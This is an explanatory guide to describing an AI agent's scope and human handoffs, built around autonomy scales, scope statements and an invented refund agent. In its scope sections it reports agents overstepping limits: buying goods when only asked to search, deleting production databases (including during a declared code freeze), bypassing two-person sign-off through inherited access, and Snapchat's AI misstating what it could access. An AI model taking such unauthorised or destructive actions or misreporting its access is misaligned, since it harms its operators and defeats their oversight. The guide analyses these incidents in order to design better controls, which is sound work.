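# Explaining to non-specialists what an AI agent handles and when a person takes over

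## Agents, stakeholders and why the division of work needs explaining

An AI agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models, pursues a goal over several steps and can act through other software. For example, a chatbot can tell a customer how to claim a refund, while an agent can look up the order, check it against the returns policy and send the money. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide which tasks the agent handles alone, which it carries out only after a person approves, and which go to a person. It also has to explain that division to people who did not build the system and cannot inspect it, but who will make decisions based on the explanation.

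### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and puts two current company definitions side by side. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's definition covers the result a customer can expect and Anthropic's covers something of how the system works, but neither indicates when a person steps in.

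*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent broadly, as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products by researchers at several universities, included only products that could work with minimal oversight, make at least three tool calls on their own, change things outside themselves and handle a range of related tasks. The broad definition is enough for explaining a division of work, since a simple system that can send money needs explaining as much as a sophisticated one.

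A tool is a function that the agent can call, either to fetch information or to change something. The model itself only produces output. When that output is a tool call, the software around the model, which developers call the harness, runs the tool and returns the result, which then feeds into the model's next output. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a repeating cycle of gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. It uses the term "action space" for all the tools, permissions and systems available to the agent. An agent with no way to make a payment cannot pay a customer, even if it tells them that the money is on its way.

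### Fixed programs and variable judgements

Most people's idea of automation comes from ordinary programs. A programmer writes out the branches in advance, the same input always follows the same branch, and anyone with enough patience could read them all. The main distinction in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, is between workflows, where code likewise fixes the path beforehand, and agents, where the model chooses the next step as it goes. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for jobs where the number of steps can't be predicted.

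The model's next step is a judgement about the case, and that judgement may differ on a second run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. They also ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two test sets, one of which simulates airline customer service. They switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the provider allowed it, but outcomes still varied from run to run.

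Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always ends the same way scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five give 0.36, and the imaginary airline's three in five give 0.04. Scores were modest across all 15 models, and the newest were not reliably better. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) later reported similar inconsistency. A Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five tries, but only 12 every time. On a common set of 50 tasks, the share of tasks whose results varied between runs ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another.

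Some of this variation is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models ten times each on 19 office tasks. The models mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1), but the details they entered, such as search phrases and date formats, varied more (0.69). Calling different tools predicted failure, while differences in these details did not. This finding applies less well to refunds, where the detail may be a sum of money. In the airline simulation, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

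They also point out that an agent which always fails on the same 40% of cases is far easier to manage than one which fails 40% of the time on any case. Someone can list the first agent's bad cases and send them elsewhere. An honest explanation of the second agent describes what usually happens and uses "always" only for steps that ordinary code carries out.

### Who needs the explanation

A non-specialist stakeholder is anyone who uses or supervises an agent, approves its actions, receives work from it or is affected by it, but lacks the training to inspect how it works. These people have very different decisions to make.

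A customer has to decide whether to leave a problem with the agent, how much to tell it, whether to act on its answer and when to ask for a person. Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, read that he could claim the discount after travelling, and bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral. The airline's policy did not allow that refund. He needed to know before he paid whether he could rely on the chatbot's answer.

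Managers who approve a deployment can learn from the same case, in which Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay damages. A manager who approves an agent is deciding how much of that responsibility to take on, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers a scale for this decision, the Allowed Autonomy Level. At the bottom of the scale, a person starts each task and can correct any mistake on the spot. Further up, agents run open-ended work across an organisation, and a failure counts as a breakdown of policy or accountability. An average success rate doesn't help much with this decision. According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous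 system.

Staff who receive cases from the agent have a narrower and more urgent problem. They must decide what to do next while a customer waits, so they need to know what the agent has already checked, what it has promised and why it stopped. They also need to know which cases never reach them. How a clerk treats an odd entry in the records will depend on whether they believe somebody looks at every refund.

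Some people never chose to deal with the agent, such as a marketplace seller whose account funds the refund or the owner of a website that an agent visits. They have to decide whether to let the agent in, block it or contest what it did, often with little information. The AI Agent Index found that websites cannot verify or control access by agents, and that only one of the 30 products it covered signed its requests cryptographically.

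Finally, auditors and regulators have to decide whether the documented division of work is the one used in practice, and whom to hold accountable if it isn't. They have little published information to work from. At the end of 2025, 25 of the Index's 30 products disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Several firms may also share responsibility, because one may supply the model, another build the agent and a third deploy it.

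Without a usable explanation, people guess what an agent will do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people, mostly regular chatbot users but all new to agents, try tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides with two commercial products, Operator and Manus. They generally completed the tasks, but many were unsure what the agent could do or what it needed from them. Takeover caused particular trouble. When Operator asked users to take control, sign in to a slide-making site and hand control back, some thought they had to make the slides themselves, and one complained that "you're throwing the job back at me". Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent, and many Operator users did not notice the errors. The study was small, covered 2025 products and had no chatbot group for comparison,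 so it can't show how much of the confusion is specific to agents. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 papers, and the first is the obvious remedy: brief users on the agent's purpose, capabilities and limits before they start, so that they trust it neither too much nor too little.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues provide a short set of terms for part of that briefing. They define autonomy as how far an agent's developers intend it, by design, to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and each of the five levels of autonomy is named after the user's remaining role.

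| Level | User's role | How the work runs | Control the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent does subtasks on request | Nothing happens until the user invokes or approves it |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | The user can take over the agent's work at any point and give it back |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most tasks, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a simple yes or no |
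| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or proposes a consequential action | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything | An emergency off switch, with activity logs for monitoring |

To show that the level is a choice, they keep one model, one set of tools and one request (for help understanding generative AI's economic impact in the United States) and redesign the agent around them five times. The differences between levels can be small. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user only to confirm it. Control also falls unevenly as the level rises. A user who is a collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, whereas a consultant may only be able to pause it and send comments. Developers can hold a very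 capable model at level 1, or let a weaker one run alone on a simple, well-bounded job, so a higher level does not imply a more capable model.

A description of an agent needs to cover its agency as well as its autonomy. Feng and colleagues distinguish the two, with agency being the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. One with a browser, a file system and a code editor has high agency, but its autonomy is lower if it keeps stopping to consult its user.

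Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy and its agency as separate choices. Safin and Balta (2026) reply in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that in regulated work the two cannot sensibly be set separately, because the less chance a person has to catch mistakes, the less the agent should be able to do. They give agency its own five levels. At the first, a model works only with the text it receives. The second adds safe internal tools, the third adds read-only access to outside sources, and the fourth adds changes that are easy to reverse, such as a draft or a pending record. The fifth adds changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They stress that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, so approval does not change it.

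Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) briefly traces their history from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea remote operation, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined, to the SAE levels for driving automation.

### An invented refund agent

Suppose that an online retailer gives an agent tools to read orders, prepare refunds and pay them. The retailer is invented, and so are its rules. They apply in this order, and the first one that fits settles the case:

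1. A customer who asks for a person gets one.
2. Cases that involve injury, legal threats or suspected fraud go to a person.
3. Refunds over $500 go to a person.
4. For refunds over $100 and up to $500, the agent prepares the refund and staff approve it.
5. For refunds up to $100, the agent pays alone if its estimated chance of error is at most 12%, and otherwise passes the case to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues also use the $500 threshold in an imaginary airline policy. The 12% reflects a trade-off between the cost of a wrong refund and the cost of a person's time.

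The order of the checks matters. A $30 refund for a kettle that burned someone goes to a person, even though the amount is well within the agent's limit. A customer with a $250 claim who asks for a person deals with one directly, rather than having a clerk approve the refund out of sight. The agent issues a $60 refund for a missing parcel if the estimated chance of error is 5% but passes it to staff if the estimate is 20%, though the two requests may look identical to the customer.

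The retailer can also promise some rules more firmly than others. Ordinary code can check a dollar limit, and the retailer can either enforce that limit in the payment software or merely state it in the model's instructions. Recognizing a legal threat takes interpretation. "My lawyer will love this" could be a threat or a joke, depending on the customer, and the agent can miss even a request for a person if it is indirect. Dollar limits also work only when the amount is right. If the agent calculates $95 for a customer whose refund should be $130, the case never reaches the staff who should have approved it.

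### Why one level number is not enough

This agent's level depends on the size of the refund. Between $100 and $500 it looks like level 4, since it prepares the refund and waits for approval. On the small refunds that it pays alone, it is close to level 5. Above $500, a person does the work and the agent has hardly any autonomy. According to Safin and Balta, a fixed pause for approval moves the effective level towards 4 at that step, removing the pause moves it towards 5, and an escalation (sending a case or decision to a person) lowers the level only for the step it affects. An agent with several kinds of step therefore has several levels. The AI Agent Index reports a related shift among agents for businesses, from levels 1 and 2 while someone is designing them to levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

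The word "user" can also cause confusion. Feng and colleagues use it to mean whoever makes the request. In the refund case that is the customer, but the approver is a member of staff. A customer who hears "level 4, user as approver" could reasonably expect the agent to check with them before it acts, when it will check with a member of staff instead.

The same level number also means different things on different scales. Level 3 on Feng's scale is the consultant. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises a scale by Mirsky on which level 3 requires an agent that can detect when a situation exceeds its competence and hand it to a person. On the Allowed Autonomy scale, A3 covers multi-step tasks under human supervision, but in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) it covers consequential actions that the agent executes autonomously within set bounds. The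 label "A3" alone therefore doesn't show whether a person is supervising.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which a third party attests the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An auditor can use that limit, but it doesn't help a customer with a $620 claim, who needs to be told that refunds over $500 go to a person and that anyone who asks for a person gets one.

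## Defining and documenting what an agent may do

A customer with a $620 claim needs only a sentence or two about who will handle it. The people who write those sentences must first agree on the agent's scope, and they may not all mean the same thing by "scope."

### Four meanings of "scope"

Someone who asks about an agent's scope may want to know what it is able to do, what its access rights permit, what the organisation has authorised it to do, or what the organisation will answer for afterwards. The answers can differ widely for the same agent. The retailer's refund agent may be able to work out a $700 refund and have a payment login that would accept it, but have no authority to pay it. If it pays anyway, the retailer bears the loss. "Scope" is clearest when it refers only to authority, meaning the authorised tasks and actions and their conditions. The others can be called ability, access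 and responsibility.

An agent's abilities and access can allow it to do more than its user has authorised. In 2025 a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study based on incident databases and press reports, that the agent bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31 and charged his card. He had authorised only a search, but few people would think to add "and don't buy any" to such a request, so he left the limit unstated. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report back would have responded to the same request with a list.

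A coding agent at the company PocketOS had wider access than anyone had intended. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It used an access token (a string of characters that works as a key for software) for the hosting service Railway. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. In roughly nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's production database and all the backups stored at the same level. Even with a perfect description of the agent's job, PocketOS could have been wrong about what the agent was able to delete.

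In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during a freeze on code and actions. The company's founder had declared the freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The instructions were clear, but the agent still had the same access as before the founder withdrew its authority to make changes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The chatbot had taken no action beyond giving the answer, which the airline had never authorised. Air Canada argued that the customer could have found the correct policy on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a good reason to count what an agent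 tells people as part of its scope.

### Enforced and instructed limits

The freeze at Replit was an instructed limit. The founder stated it to the model in words, and a model usually follows such instructions but can misread or ignore them. An enforced limit is one that software or access rights impose from outside the model, so the model cannot choose to cross it. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. Enforcing the freeze would have required removing the agent's write access to the live database until the freeze ended.

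Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to prefer enforced limits to written instructions, especially for riskier actions. Its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, now in version 1.5) recommends blocking a tool, or making it read-only, rather than telling the agent not to use it. If an agent has to follow a fixed procedure, the framework advises developers to build the sequence into the software. IMDA explains that agents can bypass or "forget" prompts, and that prompts tend to vary depending on who writes them.

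One of IMDA's case studies describes an elaborate form of enforcement at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the bank transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action against the credential and blocks anything the credential doesn't allow. The retailer needs only a simple check in its payment software, which can reject any refund over $500 from the agent, whatever the model outputs.

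An enforced limit can still be in the wrong place. The PocketOS token was an access control, and it worked as configured. Even a $100 refund limit needs exact wording. If the software checks each refund separately, two $75 refunds on one order will both go through, so it has to check the total refunded on the order.

An agent that inherits a person's access can also bypass safeguards. In December 2025, an Amazon engineer assigned the company's Kiro coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. According to Wang and colleagues, this let it bypass the two-person sign-off that Amazon normally required for changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. IMDA's rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves would not have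 prevented this, because Kiro had the same access as the engineer. IMDA also advises giving each agent its own identity and only the minimum access its task needs, for a limited time, which comes closer to addressing the problem.

Limits that depend on interpretation, such as the rule about legal threats, are hard to enforce. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work best where fixed rules cannot define the risk, and suggests adding monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable.

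An explanation should distinguish between limits that software enforces and limits that the agent is only instructed to follow. If the payment software blocks the transaction, a manager can tell staff that the agent *cannot* pay more than $100 without approval. If the limit appears only in the model's instructions, it is accurate to say that the agent *is instructed not to*. Staff who are told "cannot" will reasonably stop checking for unapproved payments over $100.

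### What the incident record can show

To study a wider range of failures than the striking ones that make the news, Wang and colleagues took a snapshot in June 2026 of two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records. They searched by product name, tag and title, removed duplicates, and compared the remaining 950 records with the news reports behind them. They then excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between an agent and a person, leaving 695 incidents.

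Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what had gone wrong in 200 of these incidents, chosen at random. Over more than 16 rounds, the team sorted the descriptions into 12 failure modes, such as limited visibility, insufficient control and no effective repair. One incident can involve several. The team also sorted all the incidents into two autonomy bands. In the low band (453 incidents), a person was involved each time the system contributed. In the high band (242), the agent led the work while the person delegated, approved or observed. To check the scheme, two researchers independently classified 139 of the incidents, and they agreed well. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.95 for the autonomy band and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes.

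The most common mode was boundary violation, with 261 incidents, 170 in the low band and 91 in the high band, or about 38% of each. Wang and colleagues define the boundary as what the user *understood* they had delegated, and they include cases where users could not tell what a system had access to, so the count is not limited to agents breaking clear rules. Snapchat's My AI, for example, told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. A tighter permission would have prevented the egg purchase, but the Snapchat user mainly needed an accurate account of what the system could access.

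The counts describe publicised incidents, not how often agents fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such collections may lean towards severe harm, consumer products and English-language news, and that they rarely include failures an organisation caught internally. The collections also don't count tasks that went well, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the 261. A check of 280 records that the search had passed over found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed a couple of hundred in all.

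All 12 modes appeared in both bands. Wang and colleagues conclude that how an organisation sets up an agent, especially how much the agent completes between points of human involvement, determines what people can see, stop and undo when it fails. That is plausible, and the egg case illustrates it, but the study can't separate the effect of the set-up from that of other factors, because the high-autonomy incidents come mostly from later years and from different products. A proper test would keep the model and the task fixed and vary only the set-up, as Wang and colleagues recommend for future evaluations.

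They ask design teams what users learn about the agent's authority, what users can see while it runs, and what they can limit beforehand. They also ask how long users have before an action takes effect, whether anyone can undo it, and what the agent carries over into its next task. An organisation that can answer these questions, whatever the answers, has most of the material it needs to describe the agent's scope.

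### Five kinds of document

Several documents describe parts of what an agent may do. They have different authors and readers, and only the scope statement and the decision-rights table describe how a particular organisation uses its agent.

| Document | Author and main readers | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | The organisation using the agent, for its managers and staff, with a shorter version for customers | Purpose; what the agent does alone, with approval and never; data it uses; each limit, and whether it is enforced or instructed; owner; version date; contact |
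| Decision-rights table | The same organisation, for managers and staff | Each decision; who proposes, approves and can overrule it; how long an approval lasts; who may change the rule |
| System card | The developer of a model or agent, for buyers, researchers and the public | Capabilities and autonomy; risks considered; tests and results; safeguards |
| Instructions for use | The provider of a high-risk AI system in the EU, for the organisation deploying it | Provider's identity and contact details; intended purpose; accuracy and limitations; foreseeable misuse; planned changes; human oversight; hardware, lifetime and maintenance; logs |
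| Autonomy certificate (proposed) | An independent body, for developers and auditors | Highest permitted autonomy level; the model, prompts and tools it covers; the operating environment |

A scope statement is mostly a list of what the agent does and does not do. The software company Workday gives users of its human resources agents factsheets with such lists, which appear among IMDA's case studies. The agents can compare candidates with job requirements, send interview reminders and collect feedback. They cannot make hiring or promotion decisions, or initiate changes to workers' records. Listing the limits is more valuable than listing the abilities, since users can discover the abilities by using the agent but may learn its limits only when something goes wrong.

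The decision-rights table names the person responsible for each decision. For the refund agent, the rows about individual refunds would repeat the five rules. An organisation is more likely to overlook the rows about the rules themselves, such as who may raise the $100 limit, who accepts a new model and who may switch the agent off. In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides such duties for an agent that drafts reports. A named owner answers for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the development team manages model updates, and subject specialists approve each draft.

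How long an approval lasts is also easy to forget. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a particular kind of command is permanent for that project. A person who clicks "approve" without knowing which applies may authorise far more than the action on the screen.

#### System cards and what developers disclose

A system card is a formal safety and evaluation document. Many cards describe a model rather than an agent, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to explain the agent. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), the researcher Leon Staufer says that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model. A card for the model inside the refund agent could report excellent test results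 without covering whether the agent applies the returns policy correctly.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded 45 items of information on each of 30 agents to find out how much developers disclose. They relied on public material and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but fewer than a quarter replied. Only four of the agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

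Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, including guardrails, risk evaluation, outside testing and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues looked for these eight items for each of the 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Chat agents had the smallest share of missing entries (44%) and business agents the largest (66%). Claude Code was the only product with public information on all eight items. Organisations like the invented retailer typically buy business agents, so they are the least likely to find the facts they need in public sources.

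A developer with an empty entry may still have done the work. Staufer and colleagues recorded what they could find and did not test the products, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks the same as one that never tests. The Index also left out agents built for a single specialised field, and its information is now almost a year old. A large buyer may get more information under a contract, and IMDA advises organisations to ask suppliers for disclosures about capabilities and data handling.

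#### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

European law will require one of these documents, but only for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which follows the AI Act as amended in July 2026, sets out the duty to supply clear and comprehensive instructions with every such system. *Article 13* itself requires the information to be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", the organisations that use the system. A deployer still has to put it into terms its staff and customers can understand.

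The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so older guides give the wrong starting date. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks, education and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system already on the market before its date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with separate provisions for public authorities.

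An agent that handles ordinary retail refunds does not obviously belong in any of these categories, so the retailer's supplier probably has no duty to provide Article 13 instructions. The retailer can still use the list of fields as a questionnaire for the supplier. Foreseeable misuse and planned changes are particularly worth asking about, because the supplier knows things about both that the retailer cannot observe.

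#### The proposed autonomy certificate

The certificate that Feng and colleagues propose would add an outside check. A developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate. Because the certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, a change to any of these could invalidate it. If the retailer gave its agent a new tool for issuing store credit, the developer would have to renew the certificate even if the five refund rules stayed the same.

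In the suggested test, evaluators would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help, then add more help in each round until it succeeded. The help it needed would determine its level. An agent that fails alone because its designers made it wait for approval would therefore get the same level as one that fails because it isn't very good, although only the first has a limit anyone should rely on.

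### What Singapore asks organisations to tell users

IMDA's framework is more specific than the other documents about what ordinary users should know. It separates people who interact with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from people who use agents in their own work. For customers the emphasis is on transparency, and IMDA suggests telling them:

- that they are dealing with an agent, at the point of interaction and not only in separate documentation;
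- which actions and decisions the agent has authority to take;
- how the organisation collects, stores and uses their data;
- what they are responsible for themselves, such as checking the agent's information;
- which person to contact if the agent malfunctions or they disagree with a decision.

People who work with agents should get all of this, plus training. IMDA's list for them includes suitable and unsuitable uses, how to instruct the agent, common failures (such as invented facts or endless loops after an error) and how to report a wrong action. IMDA also recommends practice in the underlying work, so that staff can still do the job if the agent is unavailable.

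A notice suggesting that customers check the agent's information may be sensible, since agents make mistakes. But an organisation would be unwise to assume that the notice transfers responsibility to customers, especially when they have no practical way of checking. In the Air Canada decision, the tribunal did not accept that the customer should have checked one part of the website against another.

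EU law already requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Legal 500 notes that the AI Act's transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, and that the delay for high-risk systems does not affect them. Buying a well-known product may not be enough to comply. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI by default for 21 of their 30 agents, and business platforms generally left disclosure to the company deploying the agent.

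### A one-page scope statement for the refund agent

The retailer's statement could look like this, with the five rules in the order in which they apply.

**Refund agent: scope statement**

The agent settles customers' refund requests for online orders. It uses order records, the published returns policy and the customer's messages. The retailer is responsible for every refund the agent pays and for what it tells customers.

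| Rule | Limit | Type | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer who asks for a person gets one | Instructed | The model has to recognise the request |
| 2 | Cases that involve injury, legal threats or suspected fraud go to a person | Instructed | The model has to recognise the case |
| 3 | Refunds over $500 go to a person | Enforced | Payment software rejects them if they come from the agent |
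| 4 | For refunds over $100 and up to $500, the agent prepares the refund and staff approve it | Enforced | Payment software holds the money until a member of staff approves |
| 5 | For refunds up to $100, the agent pays alone if its estimated chance of error is at most 12%; otherwise the case goes to a person | Enforced | Software checks the amount and the estimate, but the estimate can be wrong |
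| Always | The agent does not change orders, prices or customer accounts | Enforced | It has no tool or login for these |
| Always | The agent promises nothing beyond the published returns policy | Instructed | The model can misstate the policy |

The owner is the head of customer service, who approves any change to the limits, instructions, model or tools. Version 1.0 is dated 1 December 2026, and the limits were last tested on 30 November 2026. The contact for faults and disputed refunds is the refunds desk, on extension 214.

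The "Type" column shows a weakness that isn't obvious from the five rules alone. If the model misses a legal threat, only the dollar rules apply. On a $300 claim, a member of staff will still see the refund before any money moves and may notice the threat. On a $60 claim, the agent may pay, and possibly nobody will read the message. The enforced limits therefore back up the instructed ones only above $100, and the retailer most needs some other check on small claims.

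One option is a plain keyword filter that sends any message containing words such as "lawyer" or "burned" to staff. It would flag a fair number of harmless messages, such as jokes or mentions of a burned cake, and miss any threat phrased in unexpected words, but nothing a customer wrote could change its rule. Deciding which cases go to a person includes weighing those false alarms against missed cases.

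The entry for Rule 5 also has to mention that the 12% cut-off applies to an estimate. The software can enforce the cut-off perfectly while the estimate is badly wrong. A reader who sees only "enforced" might mistake the rule for a guarantee that the agent gets no more than 12% of small refunds wrong.

### Stale and unread documents

One objection to this documentation is that it soon goes out of date and few people read it. The first concern is a strong one, because suppliers replace models, developers add tools, and people adjust prompts. An outdated statement can be worse than none, because staff who trust it will stop checking for things it wrongly rules out.

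The usual answer is change control, in which certain events automatically lead to a review. IMDA's triggers include a new model or tool, a change in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and a full one for material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy. That division is risky for an agent with instructed limits, because the prompt contains those limits. An edit that makes the refund agent's instructions shorter and friendlier could also weaken the rule about injuries. The retailer should review any edit to the wording of rules 1 and 2 as seriously as a change to the $500 limit.

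Even good change control would not have helped PocketOS if its records had described the token by its intended purpose, because that description would have been wrong from the first day. Testers can catch this kind of error by trying the forbidden action in a safe environment and seeing whether anything stops it. In its guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA recommends doing this before deployment. The retailer's statement therefore has a "last tested" date beside its version date. For an enforced limit, the test can be as simple as asking the payment software for a $501 refund through the agent's login. An instructed limit needs many differently worded messages, repeated after each change of model, and a pass is only evidence of what the agent usually does.

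The usual answer to unread documents is to write them in layers, though there is less evidence that this works. Customers would see a few lines in the chat window: "You're chatting with an AI agent. It can pay some refunds of up to $100 itself. Staff approve or handle the rest. You can ask for a person at any time." Staff would get the one-page statement, and auditors the full record of settings, tests and past versions. This fits IMDA's advice to give different users different information at the point where they need it. But neither that advice nor company practice shows whether customers would understand those four sentences, so the retailer would have to test them.

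A short version such as "The agent handles refunds up to $100" would be easier to remember, but it would mislead a customer whose $60 claim goes to staff. Publishing the threshold also lets a dishonest customer claim $99 to stay under it. The retailer might reasonably leave the amount out of the public version and share the 12% figure and its signs of fraud only with staff. It would still need to include the right to reach a person, because a customer who doesn't know about rule 1 is unlikely to use it.

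A document that customers never open can still be useful. Whoever writes it has to find out whether the $500 limit is in the payment software or only in a prompt, and record who is responsible for it. After a disputed refund, a dated version shows what the retailer had authorised at the time. Both benefits depend on someone having checked the document against the system.

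## Deciding which cases go to a person

Like a keyword filter, any method of choosing cases for a person raises some false alarms and misses some cases that need one, and an organisation has to decide how many of each it can accept. It can sort cases by kind of task, before any arrive, or one by one, using an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong. The retailer does both. Its rules 2 to 4 depend on the subject or amount of a claim, while rule 5 depends on an estimate for the individual claim.

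### Sorting by kind of task

IMDA judges the risk of using an agent by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Failures are worse in fields that tolerate little error, when the agent can see sensitive data, and when it can change records that are hard to restore. They are more likely when the agent plans its own steps, when the task is complex, and when the agent reads material from outside the organisation. To illustrate reversibility, IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the company.

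IMDA also suggests that a person should approve certain actions, including irreversible ones such as making payments. On that advice, staff would approve every refund. The retailer doesn't require approval for refunds below $100 because each mistake is small, which is defensible only if somebody has worked out what the mistakes cost.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work, sorted a whole workload this way. It replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent that handles every internal request. The agent reads the ticket, assesses how urgent and complex it is, and resolves it or routes it to a person. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step, and these scores determined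 the tier for each type.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the employee who asked confirms it | No engineer is involved; a reviewer audits a selection of tickets biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to accounting categories, faulty data links between systems, failed connections | Checks logs, queries other systems, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix | A qualified engineer approves the fix before anything runs |
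| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | Engineers do the work |

Dayos says that it may automate parts of tier 3 later, once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved themselves in use.

Tiers like these are easy to explain because an employee can remember that the agent resets passwords and an engineer handles security changes without knowing anything about probability. But the tier depends on the type of ticket, and tickets of the same type can differ a lot. Dayos puts access requests in tier 1 because it considers every tier 1 action reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but that doesn't undo the disclosure if the employee has already read a salary file. Having the employee confirm the solution doesn't guard against this either, since they got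 what they asked for.

The scheme also depends on the agent classifying each ticket correctly. If it mistakes a change of permissions for a routine access request, the ticket skips the engineer. The biweekly audit could catch this, because the agent records a confidence score and its reasons for each classification. However, IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so an auditor should also check the original ticket and the result. The case study gives no error rates for any tier, so readers can't tell how well this division of work turned out.

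Dayos's questions also leave out how clear-cut a decision is. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) sorts decisions by risk and by ambiguity, meaning how far the data leave the answer open. The researchers developed the scheme from 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. They advise automating decisions that are clear and low in risk, and letting people lead on those that are unclear and risky, with AI supplying analysis. When a decision is unclear but a mistake would do little harm, as with ideas for a marketing campaign, AI can produce options for people to choose from.

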